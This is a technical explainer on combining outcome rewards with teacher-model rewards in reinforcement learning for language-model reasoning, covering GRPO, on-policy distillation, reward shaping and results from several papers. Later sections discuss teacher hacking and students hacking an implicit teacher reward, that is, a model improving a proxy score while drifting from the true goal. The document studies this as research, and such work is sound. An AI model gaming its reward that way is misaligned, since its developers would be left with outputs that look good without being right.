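# Combining outcome rewards with teacher-model rewards in reinforcement learning for reasoning: what goes wrong and why

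## Outcome rewards, teacher rewards and how they are combined

Reinforcement learning is a stage of language model training in which the model writes answers to problems and an algorithm makes those answers more or less probable, depending on a reward. For problems in mathematics and programming, the reward usually comes from one of two sources. The first is a program that checks the final answer, which is reliable but produces only one result per answer. The second is another language model, usually a stronger one, that scores each word of the answer by the probability it assigns to that word. This produces thousands of scores per answer, but none of them depends on whether the answer is right.

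Since 2025, several research groups and at least one large developer have trained models on outcome and teacher rewards together. The combination often works and is easy to implement, but it has its own failure modes. The trained model can pick up the teacher model's errors and drift toward whatever the teacher rates highly. One reward can also outweigh the other, or the two can conflict.

The *student* is the model being trained, and the *teacher* is the model that scores its output. Both handle text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, a model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, given the *prefix*, which is the prompt plus everything written so far. A *rollout* is a complete response sampled from the student during training.

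### The outcome reward

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) relies on the check alone. A *verifier*, meaning an automatic test such as a comparison with the known final answer or a run of a program's unit tests, gives each rollout an *outcome reward*, usually 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect. Training then adjusts the student so as to raise the average reward. Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *On-policy Distillation with Verifiable Reward*, write the simplest loss for this as

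$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RLVR}} = -R\sum_{t=1}^{|o|}\log \pi_\theta(o_t \mid q, o_{<t})$$

where $q$ is the prompt, $o_t$ the $t$-th token of the rollout $o$, $\pi_\theta$ the student's probability, and $R$ the reward (in this version +1 or −1). The log-probability of a rollout is just the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so $R$ ends up in front of every one of them. The token that sets up a wrong equation and the comma after it get the same push. A verdict alone cannot do better, since the verifier examines the result and not the steps.

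Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the RLVR algorithm that most of this work builds on, replaces the raw reward with a comparison. The student writes $G$ rollouts for the same prompt, and rollout $i$ gets

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

A rollout's *advantage* is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. It multiplies the update of each token, so a positive advantage raises the token's probability and a negative one lowers it. For four rollouts with rewards 1, 0, 0, 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so the correct rollout gets 0.75/0.433 ≈ 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.25/0.433 ≈ −0.58. If the correct solution is 5,000 tokens long, every token in it gets 1.73.

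Under this formula, when a fraction $p$ of the group is correct, each correct rollout gets an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$, so rarer successes get larger advantages (one success in sixteen gives about 3.87). When the whole group is right or the whole group is wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing.

Thinking Machines Lab's widely cited October 2025 post, *On-Policy Distillation*, compares training on outcome rewards to playing chess without a coach. The player learns only who won each game and has to work out from many games which moves were bad.

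### The teacher reward

In *on-policy distillation* (OPD), the student again writes the rollout, but the reward comes from the teacher. The teacher runs once over the student's text and returns the probability it would have given to each token at that point. Older forms of distillation instead train the student on text that the teacher wrote. As Thinking Machines Lab explains, the student then trains only on prefixes a strong model would reach. Once it makes a mistake of its own, it has to continue from a prefix unlike those it trained on, and the errors compound. OPD trains the student on prefixes it produces itself and still gives feedback on every token.

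The quantity that OPD minimises is the *reverse KL*, a divergence from student to teacher:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_T) = \mathbb{E}_{o\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_t \log\frac{p^S_t}{p^T_t}\Big]$$

Here $p^S_t$ and $p^T_t$ are the probabilities that the student $\pi_\theta$ and the teacher $\pi_T$ give to the $t$-th token of the rollout, given the same prefix. The divergence is zero when the two models agree at every prefix the student can reach. It is called "reverse" because it averages over the student's samples, whereas ordinary fine-tuning on teacher-written text minimises the forward KL, which averages over the teacher's. A student that minimises reverse KL tends to settle on one behaviour that is probable under the teacher rather than cover everything the teacher might do.

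Flip the sign of a single term and the result is the *teacher log-ratio*,

$$R_t = \log\frac{p^T_t}{p^S_t}$$

which acts as a reward for one token. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *KDRL*, observe that minimising reverse KL amounts to ordinary policy-gradient reinforcement learning with this log-ratio as the reward. That is why OPD is so easy to add to an existing system. In code that already penalises drift from a reference model, Thinking Machines Lab gets OPD by changing one line, so that the teacher takes the reference model's place.

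Suppose the student gives a token probability 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.25. The reward is the log-ratio, ln(0.25/0.5) ≈ −0.69, so the update lowers the student's probability for that token. If the two probabilities were swapped, the reward would be +0.69 and the update would raise the student's probability.

In a real example from Thinking Machines Lab, a 4-billion-parameter student treated a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as arithmetic and did not account for the ice melting. A 235-billion-parameter teacher gave the heaviest penalties to the tokens that began the misleading lines of reasoning, which is information that an outcome reward does not provide. But the wrong final answer received no penalty, because it was entirely predictable from the wrong reasoning before it. The log-ratio measures agreement with the teacher at a given prefix, which often coincides with correctness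 but is not a measure of it.

In practice, the per-token reward almost always credits each token with only its own log-ratio. This is a shortcut. An early token affects everything that follows, so the exact gradient of the reverse KL credits each token with the sum of its own log-ratio and all later ones. Thinking Machines Lab found no benefit from counting the later terms and dropped them. *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason for dropping them. The shortcut biases the gradient, but the worst-case bound on its variance grows with the square of the rollout's length, compared with the fourth power for the exact version. On rollouts of ten thousand tokens, most people would accept the bias in exchange for the lower bound.

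Versions of OPD differ in how much of the teacher's output they use at each position. *Full-vocabulary* OPD compares the student and teacher on every possible next token, while *sampled-token* OPD compares them only on the token the student wrote. For example, with a vocabulary of three tokens, the student might assign probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the teacher 0.25, 0.6 and 0.15. The full comparison gives a divergence of 0.196. The sampled-token version gives a teacher-to-student log-ratio of −0.69, +0.69 or −0.29, depending on which token was drawn, and these average to −0.196 over many draws. It is therefore right on average but noisy on any one draw. It is also the most common version because it takes by far the least compute. *Top-k* OPD compares the models on a short list of likely tokens, which are the student's in some implementations and the teacher's in others.

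Whether the short list helps depends on the setup and implementation. With a 7-billion-parameter student, Fu and colleagues raised the average over five mathematics benchmarks from 36.4 with sampled tokens to 41.7 with the teacher's top tokens. Much of that gap came from special tokens that the two models encode differently, and masking them raised the sampled-token version to 40.7. Lin and colleagues found top-64 OPD slightly worse than sampled-token OPD in one setting (47.4 against 47.8) and slightly better in another (21.7 against 20.9). Xu and colleagues found the top-k version unstable because they rescaled only the teacher's probabilities to the short list, so any student probability outside it drew a very large penalty. Fu and colleagues avoid this problem by rescaling both models' probabilities.

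A *privileged teacher* is a model, often a copy of the student, that scores the student's text using the answer or other information the student lacks. It can give detailed feedback even when no stronger model exists, but information about the answer may leak into what the student learns to write.

### Adding the two together

Outcome and teacher rewards are combined because each supplies what the other lacks. An outcome reward tracks correctness, but it cannot locate a mistake and gives no learning signal on prompts where every rollout fails. A teacher gives a signal on every token of every rollout, including the failed ones. But reverse KL is minimized when the student copies the teacher, mistakes included, so OPD alone does not reward the student for becoming better than its teacher. Thinking Machines Lab calls reverse KL "unhackable", in the sense that a low value always means behaviour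 the teacher rates as probable. That is true, but it does not rule out teacher hacking, in which the student gets closer to the teacher while getting further from the true target. People hope that adding an outcome reward will correct for the teacher's mistakes and let the student surpass it.

The most direct way to combine them is to add the numbers. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), from the phone and electronics maker Xiaomi, gives the formula in the form that later work usually cites:

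$$\hat{A}_t = R_t + \alpha\,\hat{A}_{\text{outcome}}$$

$R_t$ is again the teacher log-ratio. The weight $\alpha$ scales the outcome advantage, which can come from GRPO. With $\alpha = 1$ and the group of four rollouts above, the results for two sample tokens are as follows.

| Token | Teacher log-ratio | Total in the correct rollout | Total in a wrong rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student 0.5, teacher 0.25 | −0.69 | +1.04 | −1.27 |
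| Student 0.3, teacher 0.6 | +0.69 | +2.43 | +0.12 |

In the correct rollout, the token that the teacher rates low still gains probability, but less than under GRPO alone. In a wrong rollout, the token that the teacher rates high gains a little probability. These outcomes depend on $\alpha$. At $\alpha = 0.3$, the first token's total in the correct rollout is 0.52 − 0.69 = −0.17, so training lowers the probability of a token from a correct solution. The sign flips at $\alpha = 0.4$.

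Some methods related to the weighted sum keep the GRPO objective and subtract a KL term that penalises distance from the teacher. For some forms of the penalty, this gives the same update as the weighted sum. Others switch between the rewards, for example by distilling on rollouts with a positive advantage and running plain GRPO on the rest. Gating methods use the verifier's result to keep, drop or rescale the teacher's signal for each rollout or token.

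### KDRL and what followed

An early systematic study of the combination for reasoning models was KDRL, which Xu and colleagues at Huawei and the Harbin Institute of Technology published in June 2025. Their objective puts a KL term beside the outcome objective:

$$\mathcal{J}_{\text{KDRL}} = \mathcal{J}_{\text{GRPO}} - \beta\, D^{k2}_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_T), \qquad D^{k2}_{\text{KL}} = \text{average of } \tfrac{1}{2}R_t^2$$

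The squared log-ratio is a biased estimate of the divergence, but its gradient is correct on average. Differentiating $\tfrac{1}{2}R_t^2$ gives $-R_t\nabla\log\pi_\theta$, so subtracting $\beta$ times this term from the objective has the same effect as adding $\beta R_t$ to the token's advantage. KDRL therefore also uses a weighted sum of the outcome and teacher rewards, with the weight $\beta$ on the teacher reward. The more common k3 estimator gives the right value on average but the wrong gradient, and training with it scored 1.4 points lower on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems.

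Their default $\beta$ was 0.002. At that weight, the sample token above would contribute −0.0014, compared with a GRPO advantage of 1.73. Raising $\beta$ to only 0.005 made the responses lengthen quickly and lowered the outcome reward. It is a little surprising that such small weights have a clear effect. A plausible explanation is that the outcome advantages cancel within each group, especially for tokens that appear in both right and wrong rollouts, while the teacher reward at a given prefix pushes in the same direction every time.

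Xu and colleagues also tried adding the teacher signal to the reward itself. They summed the log-ratios over each rollout and added the total to the outcome reward before GRPO normalised it. Training collapsed in the early steps. Summing discards the teacher's only advantage, a separate score for each token, and makes the reward depend on the rollout's length.

In the main experiment, a 1.5-billion-parameter student that had already been through one round of reinforcement learning trained for 280 steps with 16 rollouts per prompt. The teacher was a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with an average score of 72.5. A second experiment started from Qwen2.5-3B, which had no prior reasoning training. Its teacher was a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family that had been trained with GRPO. The "annealed" rows use a schedule in which $\beta$ starts at 0.005 and falls to 0.001 over the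 first 80 steps, so that the teacher reward dominates early and the outcome reward dominates later.

| Method | Average, 1.5B student | Average, 3B student |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 51.4 | 21.3 |
| Fine-tuning on teacher text | 51.5 | not run |
| GRPO alone | 54.6 | 31.3 |
| OPD alone | 56.1 | 30.8 |
| KDRL, fixed $\beta$ | 56.8 | not run |
| KDRL, annealed $\beta$ | 57.2 | 32.5 |

KDRL, the combination, does best in both columns. However, OPD steps take longer than GRPO steps because OPD's responses are longer and need a teacher. In about 80 hours, KDRL completed 280 steps, GRPO about 460 and OPD about 200. With equal training time, GRPO and OPD scored about the same on AIME 2024, and KDRL still scored higher than both. KDRL's lead over GRPO also depended on the teacher, and was only 1.1 points on AIME 2024 with a weaker 7-billion-parameter teacher that had not been trained with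 reinforcement learning.

Four months later, Thinking Machines Lab still described combining per-token distillation rewards with whole-sequence rewards as an area for future research. By January 2026, Xiaomi had made this combination the default in MiMo-V2-Flash. By August 2026, Lin and colleagues could cite a few methods that weight the two rewards, switch between them or gate them.

They also reran the plain sum as a baseline, using Xiaomi's recipe, and it did not improve on OPD alone. Across six mathematics benchmarks, a 4-billion-parameter student learning from a GRPO-trained copy of itself averaged 47.7 with OPD plus GRPO and 47.8 with OPD alone. A 1.7-billion-parameter student learning from a 4-billion-parameter teacher averaged 20.5 with the sum and 20.9 with OPD alone. Their gated method did better, averaging 49.1 for the first student and 22.8 for the second.

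In the two papers, a plain sum scores between 0.4 points below and 1.7 points above OPD alone. The choice of weight, or luck, could account for a difference that small. The gain over GRPO alone (2.6 and 1.2 points in KDRL) looks more reliable, but much of it comes from having a good teacher.

### Use in production

Developers of large open models have taken up OPD quickly. Most of them do not mix outcome rewards into it.

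Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes using on-policy distillation (OPD) to train the smaller models in the family. The small model first trains on teacher-written answers. It then writes its own answers and is trained to bring its token probabilities closer to those of a 32- or 235-billion-parameter teacher. The report mentions no outcome reward in this second phase. Its comparison of OPD with reinforcement learning did much to popularize the method. Starting from the same 8-billion-parameter checkpoint, which scored 55.0 on AIME 2024, reinforcement learning reached 67.6 in 17,920 GPU hours and OPD reached 74.4 in 1,800. The chance of at least one correct answer in 64 attempts rose from 90.0% to 93.3% with OPD and did not change with reinforcement learning. The 1,800 hours presumably exclude the compute used to train the teacher, so the comparison is misleading for a company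 that doesn't already have one.

Thinking Machines Lab got a similar result on a smaller budget. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation (OPD) raised an 8-billion-parameter student's score on AIME 2024 from 60% to 70%. This took an estimated 9 to 30 times less compute than further fine-tuning on teacher text would have needed, though the fine-tuning figure is extrapolated. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), on Alibaba's models for images and text, also describes distillation as a separate stage from reinforcement learning on checkable tasks.

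From early 2026, developers also used OPD to merge or restore skills. The *GLM-5* (2026) report, from the Chinese developer Zhipu, describes a model that loses some earlier skills with each new round of reinforcement learning. A final OPD stage recovers them, using checkpoints from the earlier stages as teachers. The teacher log-ratio replaces the GRPO advantage entirely, so this stage uses no outcome reward. One practical benefit was that, without a group comparison, the developers no longer needed many rollouts per prompt.

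According to *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026), DeepSeek-V4 uses the full-vocabulary version with more than ten teachers. The survey places Nemotron-Cascade 2 and KAT-Coder-V2 in the same line of work. *Micius-Flash* (2026) merges four specialist teachers, each of which scores only rollouts from its own field. Its loss, which differs from the usual one, is a forward KL over the teacher's 32 most probable tokens plus one category for all the remaining probability, with no outcome term.

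Outcome rewards still shape many of these students indirectly, since their teachers were often trained with RLVR. Xiaomi is the clear case of a developer using both rewards in the same update. For MiMo-V2-Flash, a 309-billion-parameter model, it trained separate teachers for mathematics, coding, search and other fields, mostly by reinforcement learning, and then distilled them into one student with the additive formula. According to *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026), the successor, MiMo-V2.5, keeps the sum so that no single teacher's ability limits the student's. It also includes a frozen copy of the student among the teachers, to limit how much the student changes on prompts where the other teachers would push it toward unfamiliar outputs.

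The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* claims that the method preserves the peak performance of the strongest teacher in every domain, but its results only partly support this. The student beat the best teacher on eight of twelve benchmarks, including by 1.8 points on the HMMT mathematics competition and 0.2 on AIME 2025, but scored 3.9 points lower in creative writing and 6.3 lower on BrowseComp, a test of web search. It is hard to tell how much the outcome term contributed, because Xiaomi compares the sum with each reward alone only through training curves on AIME 2025 and LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, and gives no figure for the difference in the accompanying text.

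## What the combined objective asks for when the teacher is wrong

KDRL's penalty and Xiaomi's weighted sum address the same optimisation problem: raising the average outcome reward while keeping the student close to the teacher. The problem has an exact solution, so we can work out what a perfectly trained student would do with a flawed teacher. No real training run reaches this solution, but we can use it to tell which teacher errors an outcome reward can remove and which it leaves unchanged.

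### The ideal student

Let $R(y)$ be the outcome reward of a whole response $y$, and let $\beta$ be the weight on closeness to the teacher. For a given prompt, the student should maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[R(y)] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_T)$$

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) works through the general case, in which any fixed model can take the teacher's place. The probabilities of all responses must sum to 1, which a Lagrange multiplier $\mu$ enforces. Setting the derivative with respect to each $\pi(y)$ to zero gives

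$$R(y) - \beta\Big(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_T(y)} + 1\Big) + \mu = 0$$

and solving for $\pi(y)$ gives

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_T(y)\,\exp\!\big(R(y)/\beta\big)$$

where $Z$ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. The ideal student is therefore the teacher with each response reweighted by its reward. With rewards of 1 and 0, this multiplies the probability of every correct response by $e^{1/\beta}$, leaves the wrong ones as they are, and rescales. If the teacher solves a problem with probability $p$, the ideal student solves it with probability

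$$\frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + (1-p)}$$

| $\beta$ | Multiplier $e^{1/\beta}$ | Ideal student, teacher correct 1% of the time | Ideal student, teacher correct 0.01% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% | 0.03% |
| 0.2 | 148 | 60% | 1.5% |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 99.6% | 69% |

So in principle, the ideal student can still favor correct answers when the teacher is badly wrong. The multiplier grows exponentially as $\beta$ shrinks, so a modest reduction in $\beta$ can overcome a very strong preference for wrong answers. *Preference-Based Self-Distillation* (2026) proves that, in general, the reweighted teacher earns a higher reward than the original teacher. But if the teacher gives a correct response probability zero, the ideal student never writes it either, because any multiple of zero is zero.

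Suppose the teacher gives one correct solution nine times the probability of another correct solution to the same problem. Both have a reward of 1, so both get the same multiplier, and the ratio stays at 9 to 1 for every $\beta$. Under the outcome reward alone, any split between the two would be equally good. Only the KL term distinguishes them, so even a tiny $\beta$ fixes the split at the teacher's ratio. The target distribution therefore fully preserves any teacher habit that never affects the final answer. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* makes the related point that, with weak regularisation and equal verifiable rewards, the target distribution tends to concentrate its mass, which reduces variety.

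Real values of $\beta$ are often much smaller than those in the table. At KDRL's default of 0.002, the multiplier is $e^{500}$, and an ideal student would solve essentially every problem the teacher has any chance of solving. The actual student stayed well below its teacher. One obstacle is that the formula assumes every possible response is already known, whereas the student learns only from the responses it writes during training. If it solves a problem 1% of the time, about 85% of groups of sixteen responses will contain no correct answer and so provide no outcome signal.

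Converting between published weights is also awkward. In Xiaomi's form, the weight $\alpha$ on the outcome advantage plays the role of $1/\beta$. But GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which is at most 0.5 for rewards of 0 and 1. This at least doubles the outcome reward's scale, by a factor that varies with the student's success rate, so the same $\alpha$ can have different effects on easy and hard prompts.

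### Rewards that help without changing the goal

The KL form penalizes the policy for moving away from the teacher. The teacher can also be a second source of reward, which raises the question of when an added reward leaves the best behaviour unchanged. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) answered this for reinforcement learning in general in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*.

Their result concerns *reward shaping*, the practice of adding intermediate rewards to guide a learner toward a distant goal. Shaping often goes wrong, as in an example from Klassen's (2016) lecture slides on the paper, where a simulated cyclist learned to ride in circles. It was rewarded for moving toward the goal but not penalized for moving away, so each loop increased its total reward.

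The safe way to shape is to choose a *potential* $\Phi$, a number attached to each state, and to reward each step with the change in potential:

$$r'(s_t, a_t) = r(s_t,a_t) + \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

For text, the state $s_t$ is the prefix and the action $a_t$ is the next token. When the rewards for a whole response are added up, the intermediate potentials cancel, leaving the final potential minus the potential of the prompt. The same cancellation means the cyclist would earn nothing by riding in a loop. If every finished response has potential zero, the total changes by $-\Phi(\text{prompt})$, which is the same for every response to the prompt, so their ranking does not change.

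Suppose the prompt has potential 0.2. A correct three-token response passes through prefixes with potentials 0.5 and 0.1 before it ends. Its shaped rewards are +0.3, −0.4 and 1 − 0.1 = +0.9, which add up to 0.8. A wrong response that passes through prefixes with potentials 0.3 and 0.6 gets +0.1, +0.3 and −0.6, which add up to −0.2. The two totals still differ by exactly 1, but each token now has its own reward.

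Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Unless more is known about the particular problem, any change to the reward other than rescaling it or adding a potential difference can make a worse behaviour optimal. Adding a teacher reward therefore carries this risk unless the teacher reward is a potential difference.

### When the teacher's reward is a shaped outcome reward

Sometimes it does. Let the *implicit teacher reward* be the log of the teacher's probability over that of a fixed *reference model*, $\log(\pi_T/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. Unlike the teacher log-ratio, it does not change as the student trains. Suppose that someone produced the teacher by reinforcement learning from the reference model, with reward $R$ and a KL penalty of weight $\beta_T$, and that training reached the exact optimum. The formula for the ideal student then applies to the teacher. Taking logs gives

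$$\beta_T \log\frac{\pi_T(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} = R(y) - \beta_T\log Z$$

The last term is the same for every response to the prompt. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses this identity to compute a reward from two teacher checkpoints, one from before reinforcement learning and one from after.

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, proved the version for single tokens:

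$$\beta_T\log\frac{\pi_T(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)} = r(s_t,a_t) + V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t)$$

This is potential-based shaping, with $V^*$ as the potential. For a final reward $R$, $V^*(s) = \beta_T\log\mathbb{E}[e^{R/\beta_T}]$, where the average is over the reference model's continuations from prefix $s$. $V^*(s)$ roughly measures how promising the prefix is.

Suppose $\beta_T = 1$ and the reference model solves a problem 25% of the time, so $V^*$ at the prompt is $\ln(0.25e + 0.75) = 0.36$. A first step that raises the chance of success to 80% brings $V^*$ to 0.86 and receives a reward of about +0.51. One that lowers the chance to 5% brings $V^*$ to 0.08 and receives about −0.27. The original reward didn't score either step. This is the best case for combining the two rewards, because the teacher turns a single number into detailed feedback without changing the goal.

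The trouble is that the identity holds too easily. Rafailov and colleagues also showed that *any* language model is the exact optimum for *some* token-level reward, although that reward may not be well behaved. Every teacher has an implicit reward, including a teacher that has learned something wrong. The useful question is how far that reward lies from the outcome reward, once constants that depend only on the prompt are set aside. Write it as $R + e$, where $e$ is the teacher's error. Adding it to the outcome reward with weight $\lambda$ gives

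$$R + \lambda(R + e) = (1+\lambda)R + \lambda e$$

The outcome reward reduces the effect of the teacher's error but does not eliminate it. A wrong response scores higher than a correct one when its $e$ is larger by more than $1 + 1/\lambda$. This threshold is 1 with the teacher's reward alone, and adding the outcome reward raises it to 2 at $\lambda = 1$ and to 5 at $\lambda = 0.25$. Two correct responses have the same $R$, so the one with the larger $e$ scores higher, however small the difference.

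In practice, $e$ is fairly clearly not zero. *Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026) compared correct and wrong solutions to the same prompts and found that, on some tasks, the teacher gave the wrong one the higher likelihood more than half the time. Doubling the teacher's size reduced that rate by only a few percentage points. The comparison used likelihoods rather than implicit rewards, so it doesn't measure $e$ directly, but a teacher with no error in its reward would be unlikely to produce such results.

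### What the derivation assumes

The shaping argument holds only if the teacher is the exact optimum of a KL-regularised problem and the reference model in that problem is available for comparison. The student must also be able to represent the solution, and training must account for all the rewards that follow each token.

Most OPD drops the last of these, since it credits each token with only its own log-ratio. For OPD alone, this shortcut doesn't change the ideal solution, because matching the teacher separately at each prefix still reproduces the teacher. Once an outcome reward is added, the shortcut does change the solution.

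Suppose a problem's solution is two tokens long and the teacher gets each token right 10% of the time, so it solves the problem 1% of the time. At $\beta = 0.2$, the exact optimum is 60%, as before. With the shortcut, the student's odds of a right second token become $\tfrac{1}{9}e^{5}$, a probability of 94%. A right first token now has a 94% chance of leading to success, so its odds become $\tfrac{1}{9}e^{4.71}$, a probability of 93%. The student therefore solves the problem 87% of the time. The exact solution is lower because it also penalizes the first token for the divergence that a right start will lead to at the second token, and the shortcut ignores that penalty. In this example the approximation weakens the teacher's influence on the student, which may not be bad when the teacher is wrong. But it also means the formula is a guide to the direction of the effects, not their size.

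There is a second way to state what a good teacher would look like, based on the current student instead of a reference model. *A Good Self-Teacher Meets the Student Where They Are* (2026) calls a teacher *reward-consistent* if the OPD update it produces points in the same direction as the gradient of the student's expected reward. It is enough for the log-ratio to satisfy

$$\log\frac{\pi_T(a\mid s)}{\pi_\theta(a\mid s)} = \frac{1}{\beta_T}A(s,a) - \log Z(s)$$

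where $A(s,a)$ is how much token $a$ improves the student's own expected reward from prefix $s$. The proof behind Lin and colleagues' gated method assumes much the same thing, with the student before the update writing the rest of the response. Under that assumption, moving closer to the teacher is the same as raising expected reward minus a penalty for leaving the old student.

The condition is hard to meet because a token's value depends on which model finishes the response. A token that opens a difficult proof may help the teacher but not a small student that can't complete the proof. The condition also has to hold for each new version of the student, while the teacher usually stays fixed. According to *Reward-Aligned Reweighting for On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a small step toward the teacher at one prefix always lowers the reverse KL, unless the two models already agree there, but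 it raises the expected reward only if the teacher tends to favour tokens from which the student goes on to succeed.

### Turning the teacher's reward up

If the implicit teacher reward is mostly $R$, it might pay to weight it more heavily than OPD does and get a student that is better than its teacher. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning beyond Teacher*, tried this with a method they call generalized on-policy distillation (G-OPD). They began by rewriting the OPD objective with a reference model:

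$$-D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_T) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\log\frac{\pi_T(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\Big] - D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The left side is ordinary OPD. The right side is reinforcement learning on the implicit teacher reward, with a KL penalty toward the reference model and equal weights on the two terms. The choice of reference does not matter here because it cancels. G-OPD multiplies the reward by a factor $w$ (the paper writes $\lambda$), after which the reference no longer cancels. The ideal student becomes

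$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_T(y)\Big(\frac{\pi_T(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\Big)^{w-1}$$

When $w$ is between 0 and 1, the result is a blend of the reference model and the teacher. When $w$ is 1, the result is the teacher. When $w$ is above 1, the student moves past the teacher in the direction from the reference model to the teacher, which Yang and colleagues call ExOPD. In code, ExOPD adds $(w-1)$ times the implicit teacher reward to each token's log-ratio.

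They tested seven values of $w$ on a 4-billion-parameter student whose teachers were copies of the same model after GRPO on mathematics or programming. Accuracy and response length both rose steadily as $w$ went from 0 to 1. At 1.25, the student beat both OPD and the teacher on average. At 1.5, training could become unstable and accuracy fell. All their later experiments kept 1.25, with these average scores:

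| Student and teacher | Student before | Teacher | OPD | ExOPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, GRPO-trained copy, mathematics | 15.4 | 46.0 | 46.5 | 48.0 |
| 4B, GRPO-trained copy, programming | 52.4 | 61.2 | 60.8 | 62.1 |
| Same, longer-trained teacher, mathematics | 15.4 | 51.9 | 51.7 | 52.2 |
| Same, longer-trained teacher, programming | 52.4 | 63.1 | 62.9 | 64.3 |
| 4B from 30B, mathematics | 15.4 | 59.7 | 42.6 | 45.3 |
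| 1.7B from 30B, mathematics | 8.8 | 59.7 | 23.1 | 25.4 |

The student may have beaten the first teachers only because they needed more training. Another 100 steps of reinforcement learning raised the mathematics teacher's score from 46.0 to 46.9, still below the 48.0 that ExOPD reached in 50 steps. But when the teacher trained for 1,200 steps, the student's lead over it in mathematics shrank from 2.0 points to 0.3. A lead that small is hard to distinguish from noise, since OPD should at best reproduce the teacher, yet it scored half a point higher in the first row. The lead in programming held up better.

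ExOPD also beat OPD when both teachers were merged into one student, by 1.3 points in mathematics and 1.4 in programming. The gains over OPD were bigger with a larger teacher, although the students stayed far below the teacher. In that setting, the student's starting checkpoint is a questionable reference model, because the ratio then mixes what the teacher learned from its reward with general differences between a large and a small model. Using the teacher's checkpoint from before its reinforcement learning improved the results further, but developers often don't release that checkpoint, and running a larger reference model takes more compute.

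Shi, Ermon and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable On-Policy Distillation*, reran ExOPD as a baseline for their own method, in which outcome checks set the extrapolation for each prompt. Across eight mathematics benchmarks, a 4-billion-parameter student scored 65.3 with ExOPD and 64.7 with OPD, while a 1.7-billion-parameter student scored 52.3 and 50.9. The teacher scored 64.2. The gain from extrapolation therefore seems to replicate, though it is modest. Adding GRPO to OPD gained less than 0.1 points for either student, so strengthening the teacher reward helped more than adding outcome rewards.

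If the teacher were an exact optimum for $R$ with penalty $\beta_T$, then G-OPD's solution would be the optimum for the same $R$ with the smaller penalty $\beta_T/w$. Suppose the reference model solves a problem 10% of the time and the teacher 50%, a ninefold increase in the odds of success. The ideal student would then solve it 63% of the time with $w = 1.25$ and 75% with $w = 1.5$. This suggests that extrapolation works when the teacher's reinforcement learning stopped early enough to leave room for improvement, and that it should stop working when no such room remains. The smaller gain from the longer-trained mathematics teacher is consistent with this explanation.

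But the factor $w$ multiplies the whole of $R + e$. If the reference model rates two correct solutions equally and the teacher rates them 9 to 1, the ratio becomes 15.6 to 1 at $w = 1.25$ and 27 to 1 at $w = 1.5$. Adding an outcome reward instead would have left it at 9 to 1, because both solutions are correct. G-OPD uses no outcome reward, so nothing in its objective distinguishes a useful change in the teacher from an accidental one. Yang and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for the decline at $w = 1.5$, that the student hacks the implicit reward by favoring tokens whose log-ratios are very large because of bias. They don't test this directly, and ordinary instability could also explain the decline.

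Their own teachers also violate the theory's assumption that a teacher is the optimum of a KL-regularised problem, because the GRPO runs that produced them used a KL coefficient of zero. Stopping training early keeps a model near its starting point and may have a similar effect to a KL penalty, but the implicit reward is then a heuristic rather than a recovered $R$. Experiments show that it works anyway, but so far only for models of at most 4 billion parameters learning mathematics and programming.

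### Teacher hacking

All of this concerns where training would end up. In *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation*, Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025) studied how the model changes during training.

By their definition, teacher hacking occurs when further training moves the student closer to the teacher but farther from the true target distribution. The simplest case is a student that starts out closer to the target than the teacher is. In the more interesting case, the teacher is imperfect but better than the student, which improves at first and later fits the teacher's imperfections. Unlike an overfitted student, which stops approaching the teacher on new prompts, a student that hacks its teacher still does well on them by the teacher's standard.

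Normally nobody can measure the distance to the true target, so they built a setting in which a third model defines that target. This *oracle* was Flan-T5-XL, an instruction-tuned model with 3 billion parameters. The teachers and students were smaller T5 models with 77, 250 or 800 million parameters. The prompts came from XSum for summarisation, WMT-14 for English-to-German translation, and Natural Instructions for general instruction following.

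In the first stage of training, the teacher and the student each learned from a limited set of oracle responses, 50,000 for translation and 100,000 for instructions (for summarisation, the main text gives 25,000 and the appendix 100,000). Neither model received oracle data after that. In the second stage, the student learned from the teacher's full next-token probabilities on 200,000 to 500,000 prompts, with 50 passes over the data in the main experiment. Tiapkin and colleagues tracked the student's distance to the teacher (their "proxy metric") and to the oracle (their "golden metric") on held-out prompts.

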